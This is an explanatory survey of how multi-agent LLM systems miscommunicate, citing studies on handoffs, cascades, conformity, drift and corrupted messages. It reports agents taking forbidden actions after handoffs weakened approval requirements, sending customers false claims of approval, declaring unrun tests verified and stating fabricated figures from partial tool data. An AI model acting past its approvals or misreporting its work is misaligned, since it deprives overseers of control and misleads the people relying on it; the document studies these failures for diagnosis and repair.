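# Miscommunication between AI agents: how errors spread, why agents agree on wrong answers, and how to keep them on task

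## How AI agents work together and where misunderstanding begins

An AI agent is a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, running in a loop. It plans a step towards its task, acts through a tool such as a web search or a code editor, observes the result and plans again, so it can try something else if a step fails. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, distinguishes an agent from a single prompt to a model by this loop.

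Two or more agents that affect each other's work form a multi-agent system. They may be linked by messages, by calls from one program to another, or by a file that they both read and write. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new employee, in which a personnel agent processes the hire, an IT agent opens the accounts, a finance agent sets up the pay, and each needs something from the others. Much of what passes between such agents is ordinary language, which is flexible and which people can read, but which leaves gaps that the receiving agent has to fill. Testing each agent alone, however carefully, will not find those gaps, and Reid and colleagues warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

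It is hard to say how many companies run such systems. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026, few had deliberately connected agents to each other. The main exception was programming, where coding products already start several worker agents in parallel under a lead agent. Different employees' office assistants also interacted unintentionally through shared documents and calendars. Customer-facing systems were designed more cautiously, with one agent routing a query to a specialist and passing on the whole original conversation, which leaves little to misunderstand.

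### Who receives whose output

Engineers call the pattern of who receives whose output a topology. In a chain, each agent works on what the previous one produced. In a star, a hub agent gives out the pieces of a task and collects the results, and the other agents never communicate with each other. A mesh connects every agent to every other agent. Multi-agent debate usually uses a mesh, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. Agents in a shared workspace read and edit common files and may exchange no messages, so a note can influence an agent that starts work weeks after the note's writer has stopped. Real systems mix these patterns.

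In any topology, an agent can act only on its context, the text the model is given when it produces its next output. Even two copies of one agent, started from identical instructions, have separate contexts and act as separate agents. The last agent in a chain of four may never have seen the user's request, the documents behind the plan or the attempts that failed. It has a message from the third agent, which worked from a message by the second. In a mesh of six agents that each post once per round, an agent receives five messages for every one it writes. In both cases, most of the agent's information about the task comes from text written by other agents.

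The messages agents send each other seldom show what their claims are based on. "The supplier has confirmed the price" reads the same whether the sender saw a written confirmation, inferred one from a friendly email, or made it up.

### What a one-way handoff leaves out

People cannot see into each other's heads either, and conversation has a routine for coping with this. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe it under the name grounding: the joint work by which speaker and listener come to believe that the listener has understood, well enough for the purpose at hand. (Writers on AI also use "grounding" for tying a claim to evidence outside the agents' own talk, a related but different idea.)

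They describe saying something as only half of a contribution to a conversation. In the presentation phase, one person says it. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood, and the speaker notes that evidence. In one of their recorded examples, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She misses the end of the question and asks "have a car?", he confirms, and she answers no. If she hadn't checked, he would not have succeeded in asking her the question, even though he had said it.

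Speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, not just an absence of complaints. Clark and Brennan list three kinds: an acknowledgement such as a nod or an "uh huh", a reply that fits, and unbroken attention. Speakers want stronger evidence when more depends on being understood. When exact wording matters, people repeat it back. In one set of calls to British directory enquiries, callers repeated more than 70% of the numbers the operators gave them. When the evidence shows a misunderstanding, the speaker and listener correct it, preferably at once, because one misunderstanding tends to lead to another.

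A handoff is the passing of work from one agent to another through a message, summary, plan or file. A one-way handoff has only a presentation phase. Clark and Brennan distinguish hearing the words correctly from understanding what the speaker meant. Text sent between programs usually arrives with the words intact, but nothing in a one-way handoff tests whether the receiving agent has understood them as the sender meant them.

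In conversation, a fitting reply is among the best signs of understanding because the first speaker sees it and can object. In a chain of agents, the receiver's work doesn't supply this evidence, because its output goes to a third agent. The sender is best placed to notice a misreading, but it never sees that output and may already have stopped running.

Letters and emails have a similar weakness. Clark and Brennan note that writers compensate by revising before they send, because readers can't easily correct a misunderstanding. This works only if the writer can guess what the reader doesn't know. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot tells a booking agent that an employee needs flights to Sydney and two nights in a hotel near a conference venue. The request is accurate but incomplete. The booking agent assumes, as it usually does, that the traveller is an executive leaving from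 head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A question would have prevented this, and agents can ask one with far less time and effort than an exchange of letters takes. The missing acceptance phase is therefore largely a design problem, and solving it means giving the receiver a way to question the sender and a reason to do so.

### Four ways to go wrong

A misunderstanding at a handoff is only one of the ways agents that talk to each other end up wrong. These ways are easier to tell apart with an invented example, in which a school asks a team of agents to plan a museum visit for sixty pupils.

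**Meaning lost at a handoff.** The research agent reads on the museum's website that groups pay less on weekdays in term time. It writes to the planning agent, "Reduced group price available." The planning agent picks a Saturday. The message is true, but it omits the weekday and term-time condition, which remains only in the research agent's context. If the booking goes through without an error signal, this is also a silent failure.

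**A cascade.** Suppose instead that the research agent misreads a £16 ticket as £6. The planning agent multiplies by sixty, the budget agent approves £360, and a fourth agent writes to the parents asking for £6 each. The arithmetic is correct, but the school is £600 short. This is a cascade as Reid and colleagues define it, because each agent accepted its predecessor's wrong output as valid input. A single agent can also build on its own mistake, but it would still have had the museum's price page in its context when it did the budget, whereas the budget agent never had that page.

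**False consensus** is stable agreement on a wrong conclusion. Suppose three agents have to decide whether a museum opens on a bank holiday Monday. Two of them, built on the same model, answer yes because museums often do. The third has found a closure notice and answers no, but it switches to yes after reading the other two answers, so the recorded answer is a unanimous yes. This example shows two ways agents can reach false consensus. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the second yes added little evidence to the first. Agents also often move towards their peers' answer simply because their peers hold it, as the third agent did, which researchers call conformity.

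**Shared-understanding drift.** The school keeps the team on for the year with a standing request for low-cost trips, and the agents store their notes in a common file. In autumn, one agent records a good trip at £12 a head. The agent planning the next trip takes £12 as the going rate for "low-cost", but coach fares have risen, so its plan comes out at £14. The plan after that starts from £14. By summer a £25 outing is listed in the file as low-cost, and every agent that opens the file plans accordingly.

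The last case is an example of drift, in which a group's shared terms and facts move away from the truth, or from the request, while each agent reasons validly from what it has. An early fabrication can contribute to drift, but it can also happen without one. Reid and colleagues write that drift has "neither a seed error nor a decision point", and in this case nobody misread a price and no vote changed the meaning of the phrase. That makes the fault harder to find afterwards. The £6 ticket can be traced to one misread page and the bank holiday to one vote, but the £25 outing came from a series of defensible steps, and only a comparison with what the school meant in September would expose the fault. Different failures therefore need different safeguards, some at the message, some at the vote and some at the original goal.

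The boundaries between the four failures are partly a matter of choice. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues listed six failures, including conformity and agents' use of the same model. A year later, they reclassified those two as conditions that make false consensus more likely. The later scheme is more useful because it separates what goes wrong from why.

The way a group of agents is organised seems to influence which failure it is prone to. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which groups had to settle on a probability. In a chain, later agents committed to a confident figure without checking that earlier ones had found any real evidence. In a group whose members criticised each other's answers, the agents abandoned a correct minority view. In a group that had to reach a consensus, the agents anchored on the midpoint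 of their estimates. With only one case for each design, these results can only suggest where to look for failures.

### What went wrong in recorded runs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) presented what was, to their knowledge, the first classification of these failures based on records of actual runs. They started with more than 150 traces (complete logs of single runs) from five open-source systems. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines each. The systems included MetaGPT, which imitates a software company as an assembly line of roles, and AppWorld, in which a supervisor directs agents for services such as Gmail and Spotify.

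Six experienced annotators each spent more than 20 hours on the work. They started without a list of failures, labelled whatever they saw going wrong, compared labels, and continued until further traces turned up nothing new. Three of them then labelled the same traces independently to test whether they understood the definitions the same way. Their agreement was initially 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and reached 0.88 after rounds of splitting, merging and rewording the categories. The team then gave the definitions to OpenAI's o1 model, whose labels agreed with the experts' at 0.77. This made it practical to label many more traces, and the conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* covers more than 1,600 from seven systems.

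The classification has fourteen kinds of failure in three groups:

| Group | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | ignoring the task's requirements, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not recognising when to stop | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | withholding information, not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input, wandering off the task | 32.3% |
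| Verification of the result | stopping too early, checking incompletely or wrongly | 23.5% |

An earlier version of the paper, from April 2025, used about 200 traces and found shares of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, so the order stayed the same as the collection grew. Miscommunication in the narrow sense is the middle row, about a third of the total. The groups are less separate than they appear in the table, since a lost conversation history counts as a design fault but leaves an agent as uninformed as a bad message would. The shares also don't reflect how much damage each failure did. The study is better evidence on handoffs and cascades than on the other two failures in the school example, because most of its systems divided work between roles and did not vote, and a single run gives drift little time to develop.

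Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs on two of the systems: better instructions to the agents, and a changed topology. ChatDev, another imitation software company, solved 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%) before any change, 11 (34.4%) with new instructions and 13 (40.6%) with a new topology. New instructions helped more with AG2, a general framework for building agents. When it ran on GPT-4, its score on mathematics problems rose from 84.75% to 89.75% with new instructions, but only to 85.50% with a new topology. Even with the new topology, ChatDev failed at more than half of its tasks. Cemri and colleagues concluded that simple fixes were not enough. They conjectured that better models would not be enough either, because organisations of capable people fail when their structure is bad.

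Six of the systems in the study, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3, failed at between 41% and 87% of their tasks, on benchmarks too different to compare with each other. These rates are now out of date. As of December 2026, those models are several generations old, and the length of task that an agent can finish alone has grown quickly, above all in software. The study's categories have lasted better, and later researchers still use them to sort their own cases.

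Finding out whether successful runs contain the same errors as failed ones requires examining both, as Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) did in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They studied debate groups built on open-weight models, from LLaMA-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B, and had a model label 500 successful debates without telling it how each had ended. At least one error appeared in 91.2% of these successes. Faulty reasoning was equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Failures to recover, such as ignoring a correction, appeared in 37% of the successes and 94% of the failures. Part of that gap nearly follows from the definitions, since a debate in which agents correct their errors will usually end well. The equal rate of faulty reasoning doesn't follow from the definitions, and it suggests that whether a group fails depends less on whether an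 agent makes a mistake than on how the others respond to it.

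## How instructions and findings change when one agent summarises them for another

Most handoffs between agents are summaries, because context is limited and an agent that only has to send a file seldom needs everything an earlier agent read. The receiving agent then works from the summary instead of the original. Several experiments in 2026 measured what these summaries leave out. Often they kept the main facts but left out how the next agent should treat them, such as that a permission was still outstanding or that a view was only one manager's opinion.

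*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team of agents that has to send a redacted vendor summary outside the company before a deadline. A reviewing agent reads the full policy and finds that the file needs a security review first, and that approval is missing. The handoff mentions the approval but describes it as a formality to complete afterwards, which "should not block the deadline". The executing agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the file anyway, though nobody has given permission since the review. A keyword search for "approval" would not reveal that the handoff had turned a requirement into a formality, because the word is still there.

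### Mentioned but no longer binding

Sun and colleagues distinguish between semantic availability, which means the next agent can still read the information after a handoff, and operational preservation, which means the information still restricts what that agent may do. A check for factual accuracy can miss a loss of operational preservation, because "security approval is pending" is true whether or not the next agent treats it as a reason to stop.

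Their experiments use blockers, which are unresolved conditions that rule out certain actions until someone resolves them. They describe a blocker by four fields:

- The stop status marks an action as forbidden for now (don't send the file).
- The prerequisite is the condition that would lift the ban (security approval for this file).
- The owner is whoever has the authority to resolve it (the security reviewers).
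- The fallback is what the agent may do in the meantime (request approval).

An agent needs the prerequisite field to know when the ban ends, and the fallback field to know what it may do in the meantime if it has a deadline.

Each test episode had a reviewer with full information, a handoff, and an executor that saw the handoff and the goal but not the policy behind them. There were 1,296 episodes across six model configurations: MiniMax-M2.7, two sizes of Qwen3.5, GPT-5.4-mini, and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without extended reasoning. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every episode, so any distortion of it happened in the handoff.

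Sun and colleagues then varied the handoff. In some episodes the handoff kept the blocker unchanged. In others the model writing the handoff had to compress the review, fit it into an existing plan, or pass the unresolved approval on to a later agent, which they call ownership deferral. They counted a blocker as weakened, or "deactivated", if the handoff omitted it, postponed it, turned it into a caveat or lost fields the next agent needed. They separately counted how often the executor chose a forbidden action.

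| Handoff | Blockers weakened | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker carried forward unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Compression over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Ownership deferral | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated assurances that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Blocker fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Similar past case offered as precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Compression that kept the record's structure | 27.8% | 0% |

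The damaging wording was often unremarkable. One compressed handoff left out that a ticket's approval was not transferable, and so extended the approval to a copy of the ticket. Another implied that a file was ready to share once it had been redacted.

These percentages measure how much harm such handoffs do, not how often agents would write them unprompted. The experimenters supplied the plan, the assurances or the deferral. They also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and to let mere caveats pass, which a more suspicious executor would not do.

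### Why the most damaged handoffs did not cause the most forbidden actions

Compression over several steps damaged almost every blocker, yet it led to about half as many forbidden actions as ownership deferral. These results can differ because the first column measures the quality of a text, while the second measures what an agent did after reading it.

Compression mostly removes information. The compressed handoffs lost the owner in 88.9% of episodes, the stop status in 86.1% and the prerequisite in 73.6%. This leaves the executor with little reason to stop, but no particular reason to go ahead either. Ownership deferral, by contrast, makes the approval seem to be taken care of. In one example, a note in memory looked like an authorisation, while the duty to check it passed to the executor with no one named as responsible. The apparent approval gives the executor a reason to act, which is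 probably why it acted more often.

The fallback seems to matter too. Compression that kept the record's structure lost the fallback in only 2.8% of episodes, and no executor took a forbidden action. In the "restart state" condition, the handoffs weakened half of the blockers but never lost the fallback, and the rate of forbidden actions was 1.4%. In conditions that lost the fallback in 35% to 54% of episodes, the rate was around 30%. These are only a handful of conditions, but the results fit the idea that agents tend to take a safe alternative when they have one. Sun and colleagues' repair tests also fit this idea. Restoring the fallback alone cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to 10.9%, and restoring the stop status alone cut them to zero.

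The ranking is less certain than the distinction behind it. For the compression condition, a model simulated the whole sequence of steps in a single response, whereas ownership deferral was a single handoff. When Sun and colleagues rebuilt the workflow in two common agent frameworks, compression led to forbidden actions in 6 of 8 episodes in AutoGen and 7 of 8 in LangGraph. Ownership deferral led to them in 6 of 8 in AutoGen and 5 of 8 in LangGraph.

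A further test varied how much the model compressed the text. A light summary weakened a quarter of the blockers and caused no forbidden actions. An ordinary two-step handoff weakened all of them, and executors took the forbidden action in 54.2% of episodes. This rose to 83.3% with three steps and language about a shared commitment to deliver. Testing only the final action would have made the light summary look harmless, even though a quarter of its texts were unfit for the next agent to rely on.

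Models differed a great deal. Over all conditions, including the undamaged ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro weakened 70.4% of blockers without extended reasoning and 64.8% with it, but its rate of forbidden actions rose from 43.1% to 58.3%. GPT-5.4-mini weakened 22.7% of blockers and never took a forbidden action. In a smaller check on other models, GPT-5.4 weakened 2.9% without extended reasoning and 17.6% with it. Choosing a different model therefore helped a lot, but extended reasoning did not reliably help.

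Other work points to the same weakness outside approvals. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) used 36 scenarios with 72 markers that limit how an agent may use a fact. The markers include limits on the audience ("Only tell the coordinator I am unavailable"), bans on disclosure, hedges, and attributions to a private source. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the handoffs in that study kept the facts but dropped the markers. It also cites a test of a 32-billion-parameter model on a finance benchmark, where the weakening of policy facts rose from 0% with a single agent to 85% when one agent briefed others. One likely reason is that a summariser keeps the information the task needs and leaves out restrictions because the task can be done without them.

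### How an approval appeared over five handoffs

Sun and colleagues saw a firm finding become more tentative. A tentative remark can also come to read as a decision. To study this, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built a small simulated business for *EAIR*, a Microsoft-led study of agents in company workflows.

A customer wants an 18% discount on a renewal. In a recorded meeting, a finance manager says they are personally inclined to support it based on the numbers, but this is not the finance department's position. Only the pricing committee can approve the discount, and it was not at the meeting and does not know about the request. One agent, the only one that sees the transcript, summarises the meeting. Other agents use the summary to update the customer database and the sales forecast and to draft an email to the customer. A sales agent then sends, edits or holds the email, and another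 agent answers any requests for approval. The team goes through the workflow twice.

In one run that Ma and colleagues trace in detail, the approval took five handoffs to appear:

1. The first summary dropped the manager's hedge.
2. The database entry recorded the request as under review, though nobody had submitted it.
3. The next two handoffs still carried the requirement for approval.
4. The last one merged the conflicting versions into a claim that the discount was approved, and the sales agent sent it.

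The same sales agent had earlier recognised that approval was missing.

Across 150 episodes, the study could assess 146 first summaries. The hedge was missing from 137 of them (93.8%), but only 3 misstated whether anyone had made a decision. That error occurred mainly at the next step, in the customer database, where 43 of 150 entries contained it. The status field there offered four fixed values, none of which meant "one manager likes it and the committee hasn't seen it", and the accompanying note could hold only 200 characters. By then the summary had usually lost the hedge that might have made an agent hesitate over which value to choose.

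In 50 episodes, an agent had to combine the database and the deal summary when they disagreed. It chose the version with the stronger commitment 41 times and the weaker one 9 times, and it never pointed out the contradiction. Agents preserved what the discount covered far more accurately than whether anyone had agreed to it, with errors in the deal's scope in at most 3.3% of documents at any step.

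Ma and colleagues found signs of a changed meaning in 96 episodes, and later steps caught the error in 60 of them before it reached the customer. The sales agent's decision to send, edit or hold the email accounted for 35 of the 60, so the workflow depended heavily on that one check. The check worked partly by holding emails back. Agents sent an email in only 100 of the 150 episodes, and 38 of those emails misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval.

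Ten models ran the workflow, fifteen episodes each, with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge. Every one of them sent at least one false email:

| Model | Episodes with a false email (of 15) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1 |

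Easing the deadline pressure mainly made the agents less likely to email the customer at all. In the standard version, the financial quarter ended in 18 days. Ma and colleagues also ran a version in which it ended in 120 days and the meeting contained no talk of urgency. False emails fell from 9 in 30 episodes to 5, but the total number of emails sent also fell, from 21 to 13, so the share that were false hardly changed, from 43% to 38%.

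Telling the merging agent to prefer the less committal version worked better, as it also brought false emails down to 5, but out of 21 sent. Adding approval fields to the database had the opposite effect, with 12 false emails out of 25, and agents consulted the approver least often in that version. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents may take a filled-in approval field as evidence that somebody carried out the review. Each version ran for only 30 episodes, so differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

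The same hardening also happens in systems that weren't designed to provoke it. As part of a procedure for diagnosing and repairing workflows, Ma and colleagues used an auditing agent to read 100 of the traces that Cemri and colleagues had collected. In one trace, a coding agent reported that it still had to install a library before it could run a test, and included the output it expected. The planning agent mistook this prediction for a real result and declared the fix verified. In another, the task asked for a count of edits up to June 2023. A web-searching agent returned a total that included edits from 2025, and the lead agent gave it as the final answer without a caveat.

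Agents that can see the evidence themselves sometimes revise the position they receive. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), each agent passed on a position, a confidence score and a reason. When the position an agent received differed from the judgement it would have formed from the evidence alone, it changed that position 42% of the time and moved on average about a quarter of the way towards its own judgement. The written reason influenced later agents more than the numbers did. By contrast, the later agents in Ma and colleagues' workflow had no transcript to check.

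### From product report to advertisement

Each agent's role also affects what information it leaves out. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set up a chain of three agents that turns a technical report into an advertisement. An engineer agent, the only one that sees the report, interprets it for a designer agent, which writes the copy. A product manager agent then polishes the copy.

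They ran the chain three times for each of five products and had GPT-5 score the advertisement against the report from 1 (fully faithful) to 10 (fabricated). Average scores for the products ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. A score of 4 to 6 means that the advertisement leaves out important limits, for example by calling a device "beach-ready" when it is waterproof only in a pool. A score of 7 to 8 means severe inaccuracy. Of the 61 changes that Huang and colleagues classified, 32 were omissions, 24 exaggerations, 3 misrepresentations and 2 fabrications.

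The omissions fit the pattern of the other experiments, but the exaggerations are harder to attribute to the handoffs. Advertising copy tends to exaggerate, and none of the agents were told to stay close to the report. The experiment also didn't test a single agent writing the advertisement directly from the report, which might have produced much the same text. The result is better evidence that agents in such a chain don't correct the loss of a condition than that the chain causes it.

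### Handing over what the writer has not worked out

In all these cases the first agent had the relevant fact. Agents also hand over unfinished work, when they have seen some of the evidence but don't yet know what it means. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text-based games, or worlds, to measure what happens in these handovers.

Each world has hidden rules. In one, the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has first made one further move. If the agent takes too long, the attempt ends. The agent has to work all this out from what the lamps do and how its attempts end. Every attempt starts from a different layout, so a successor needs to know the rules and can't just copy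 a winning sequence of moves.

The rules fit in a short note, so a lack of space can't explain an agent's failure to pass them on. Liu's own note for each world takes at most 300 characters. With that note, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the weaker models in the study, reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts, compared with 0.6% without it.

Liu compared a single agent that made eight attempts and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that made one attempt each. Each agent in the chain passed a 300-character note to the next. All six models did worse in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had after four attempts, and for the other two, about as well as it had after two and a half to three. The chain lost between 19% (GPT-6 Astra) and 48% (GPT-5.6 Luna) of what the single agent had gained from experience.

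The chain differs from the single agent in several ways at once, so Liu added two versions in between. In one, the next agent still received 300 characters, but the agent that wrote them could read the complete record of all earlier attempts. In the other, there was no note, and each new agent received the complete record. These are the scores of GPT-6.1 Sol, out of 5, averaged over the last four attempts in the ten worlds where its chain lost most:

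| What the playing agent had | Score |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one attempt (R) | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length written from the complete record (C) | 3.47 |
| The complete record (F) | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every attempt (M) | 4.24 |

The total loss, M − R, then splits into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

M − F is the loss from changing to a new agent, which is within the margin of error of zero here. F − C is the loss from summarising the record once in 300 characters. C − R is the loss from writing each note from the previous note, and it makes up 70% of the total loss. That share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also worse at summarising a full record. Liu picked these worlds because the loss in them was large, so the result for all 56 worlds is a fairer guide.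 Across all 56, access to the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that GPT-6.1 Sol lost.

The notes help explain this. The chain was good at passing on conclusions but poor at reaching them. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes kept a correct fact from one note to the next 89% of the time, but a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. When a note contained a wrong statement, the next note repeated it 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. Some rules become visible only when an agent compares several attempts. If an early agent sees a lamp blink but leaves it out of its note because it doesn't know that it matters, a later agent that sees the lamp blink again has nothing to compare it with.

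Better instructions to the writer made little difference. Liu asked for a revision of the inherited note, and for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, but GPT-6.1 Sol's score stayed between 1.57 and 1.98 at the same note length. Allowing 1,500 characters raised the ordinary chain's score to 3.83, probably because the longer notes had room for raw observations as well as conclusions. Allowing 3,000 characters brought no further gain.

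This is relevant to long-running agents, which commonly keep a running summary and fold each new stretch of work into it, so every version is a summary of a summary. Liu recommends storing the full record outside the working context and giving it to whichever agent writes the next summary. The worlds are small and artificial, and Liu doesn't expect the size of the loss to carry over to real work such as software engineering.

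Better models didn't eliminate the problem either. The chain lost almost nothing (0.03 points) in worlds that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve within two attempts, because one agent could work out the rule and state it. It lost 1.01 points in worlds that the model solved only after the fourth attempt or never. The weaker models lost most in worlds that the strongest models found easy. Each model lost most on the problems it could only just solve, so using a stronger model shifted the loss to harder problems.

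## Incomplete and corrupted messages that no agent notices

A message can also lose content after its sender writes it correctly. A connection may drop before the whole text arrives, a queue may deliver an old version, or the software that carries messages between agents may cut one short. Whether anyone notices depends a good deal on the kind of program that receives the message.

Ordinary software usually checks the form of a message before using it. A payment program that needs an amount, a currency and an account number will normally return an error if the currency is missing, because its next instruction needs that value. Some software is less strict. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) notes that internet engineers long followed the advice to be "liberal in what you accept". But even a liberal program accepts only the irregularities its programmers allowed for.

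A language model has no such limits built in. It continues whatever text is in its context, even when part of a message is missing. Given a contract summary that omits the termination clause, a model can still write fluent advice based on the remaining clauses.

Standard message formats don't solve this problem. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) compares 18 protocols for agents, including MCP, which connects models to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other. Most specify how messages are sent and structured, but only a few, such as A2A, Agora and PXP, explicitly support asking for clarification or checking an interpretation. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) gives the example of a correctly formatted request to book a flight, where the protocol doesn't check that both agents mean the same thing by "New York".

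In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how well checks on form catch errors by injecting 15 kinds of fault into three multi-agent systems running on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. When they damaged a tool call, the systems' built-in parsers and retries reacted in at least 85% of cases and fixed every fault they reacted to. When they replaced a fact with a plausible falsehood in MetaGPT, the same kind of mechanism reacted in only 5.5% of cases with DeepSeek-V3 and 42.2% with GPT-5.

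### Damaging messages on purpose

The most detailed study of such faults is *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers damaged messages between agents and tracked the effects across more than 29,000 runs. The 100 tasks covered five domains: online shopping, shop administration, a Reddit-style forum, repairs to software projects, and office work. The researchers tested three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B) in three topologies.

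In the simplest topology, a planner sends a request to a worker, which uses tools and passes its findings to a verifier, which reports to an agent that makes the final decision. Zhou and colleagues intercepted messages at three points in this workflow:

- **Requests** tell an agent or a tool what to do.
- **Observations** bring back the result, such as the contents of a web page.
- **Evidence handoffs** carry the worker's findings to the agent that checks them or decides.

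The interceptor damages a message after the sender has written it and before the receiver reads it, so the fault is in the message and not in either agent's reasoning. The comparison runs use the same interceptor, but it passes their messages on unchanged.

They then traced each fault in three steps. First, they recorded what the receiver saw, such as a message with missing fields. Next, they looked for a resulting change in the system, counting altered information as a change only if a later agent accepted or used it. Finally, they scored the task independently of the first two steps. Keeping the steps separate is useful because a fault can visibly change what the agents do without ruining the result, as happened in 1,457 runs.

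The main experiment used six faults. In one, a request never arrived. The other five affected the evidence handoff, with evidence arriving incomplete, altered, out of date, too late or not at all. A fault took effect in 15,882 runs. It changed something in the system in 89.4% of them, and 80.2% ended in failure.

That 80.2% is weak evidence of how often a faulty message ruins a task in practice, because Zhou and colleagues chose the faults and aimed most of them at one point, where two of the three topologies had no alternative route. Some of the tasks would also have failed without any fault.

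In a separate set of 3,600 runs, Zhou and colleagues disturbed the network underneath the agents instead of the messages themselves. In 36.0% of these runs, they recorded no effect on what the agents received. Delays caused late messages or timeouts, but corrupted data packets never led an agent to accept altered content. In practice, altered messages are therefore more likely to originate in the software that stores, matches and forwards them than in the network.

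### Which failures gave no warning

Zhou and colleagues counted a failure as silent if the run continued past the fault without rejecting the message or stopping, and the task then failed. They had complete records for 8,335 failures, about two thirds of the total, and 20.7% of those were silent. The rate varied enormously with the type of fault:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
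| Evidence arrived incomplete | 76.2% |
| Evidence arrived altered | 26.3% |
| Evidence was out of date | 10.0% |
| Request never arrived | 2.3% |
| Evidence arrived too late | 0% |
| Evidence never arrived | 0% |

Losing part of a message was thus much harder to notice than losing all of it. A missing handoff leaves the next step with no input, so the run shows a fault, but an agent that receives half a handoff has enough to carry on. Incomplete evidence alone accounted for 69.6% of all silent failures.

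The overall figure of 20.7% depends on the mix of faults, and it would have been higher with more incomplete messages. It also depends on what counts as silent. *MAESTRO* (2026), which injected no faults, reports that about 75% of failures in multi-agent systems were silent. It counts every failure that produces a plausible but unusable answer and no system error.

In one of the forum tasks, the worker sent its evidence to the verifier, and the interceptor removed three required fields on the way. The message was still valid in form. The verifier accepted it, although the task's rules required rejecting it, and nothing later in the workflow flagged a problem. The run counted as a failure even though the final answer was correct.

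Whether that should count as a failure depends on how the answer will be used. For some tasks, Zhou and colleagues required evidence as well as the answer, so a right answer without evidence failed. An auditor would agree with this rule, but someone who only wanted the answer would not need the evidence. In some of the silent failures, then, the answer was right and only the evidence was missing. These failures are still dangerous, because a verifier that accepts a right answer without evidence would presumably accept a wrong one too.

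### Why a verifier overlooks a gap

Language models are much worse at noticing that something is missing than that something is wrong. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its elements removed, and asked which were missing. The best model averaged 71.2 out of 100. Three of the models also had to find inserted lines, and scored between 86 and nearly 100. Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is the attention mechanism, which relates pieces of text to each other, because a gap contains no text to relate. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which fits this explanation. These models date from early 2025 and are now well behind the best.

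*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a task closer to a verifier's, in which models checked clinical notes against the transcript of the consultation. Across eight ways of setting up the check, the models scored a note with added or altered content below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Rewording the question and taking several votes hardly helped. Asking the model to list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note did help, though the model still found only 25% to 37% of the flawed notes.

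A verifier in a chain is worse off than these models because it may have no transcript to compare the message with. But the forum task had a list of three required fields, so a conventional program could have checked for them before the verifier read anything.

Agents respond in a similar way to faulty results from tools. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents on 30 tasks with faulty tools, in 2,100 runs. When a tool refused access, in 78.1% of runs the agents reported that they couldn't get the data, and in 15.3% they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. When a tool returned part of the data as if it were everything, they stated such answers in 38.3% of runs. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000, the correct sum of the half of the rows it had received, when the true total was $48,750. Adding an instruction never to make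 up values didn't reduce these errors, which is unsurprising because the tool's output didn't show that rows were missing.

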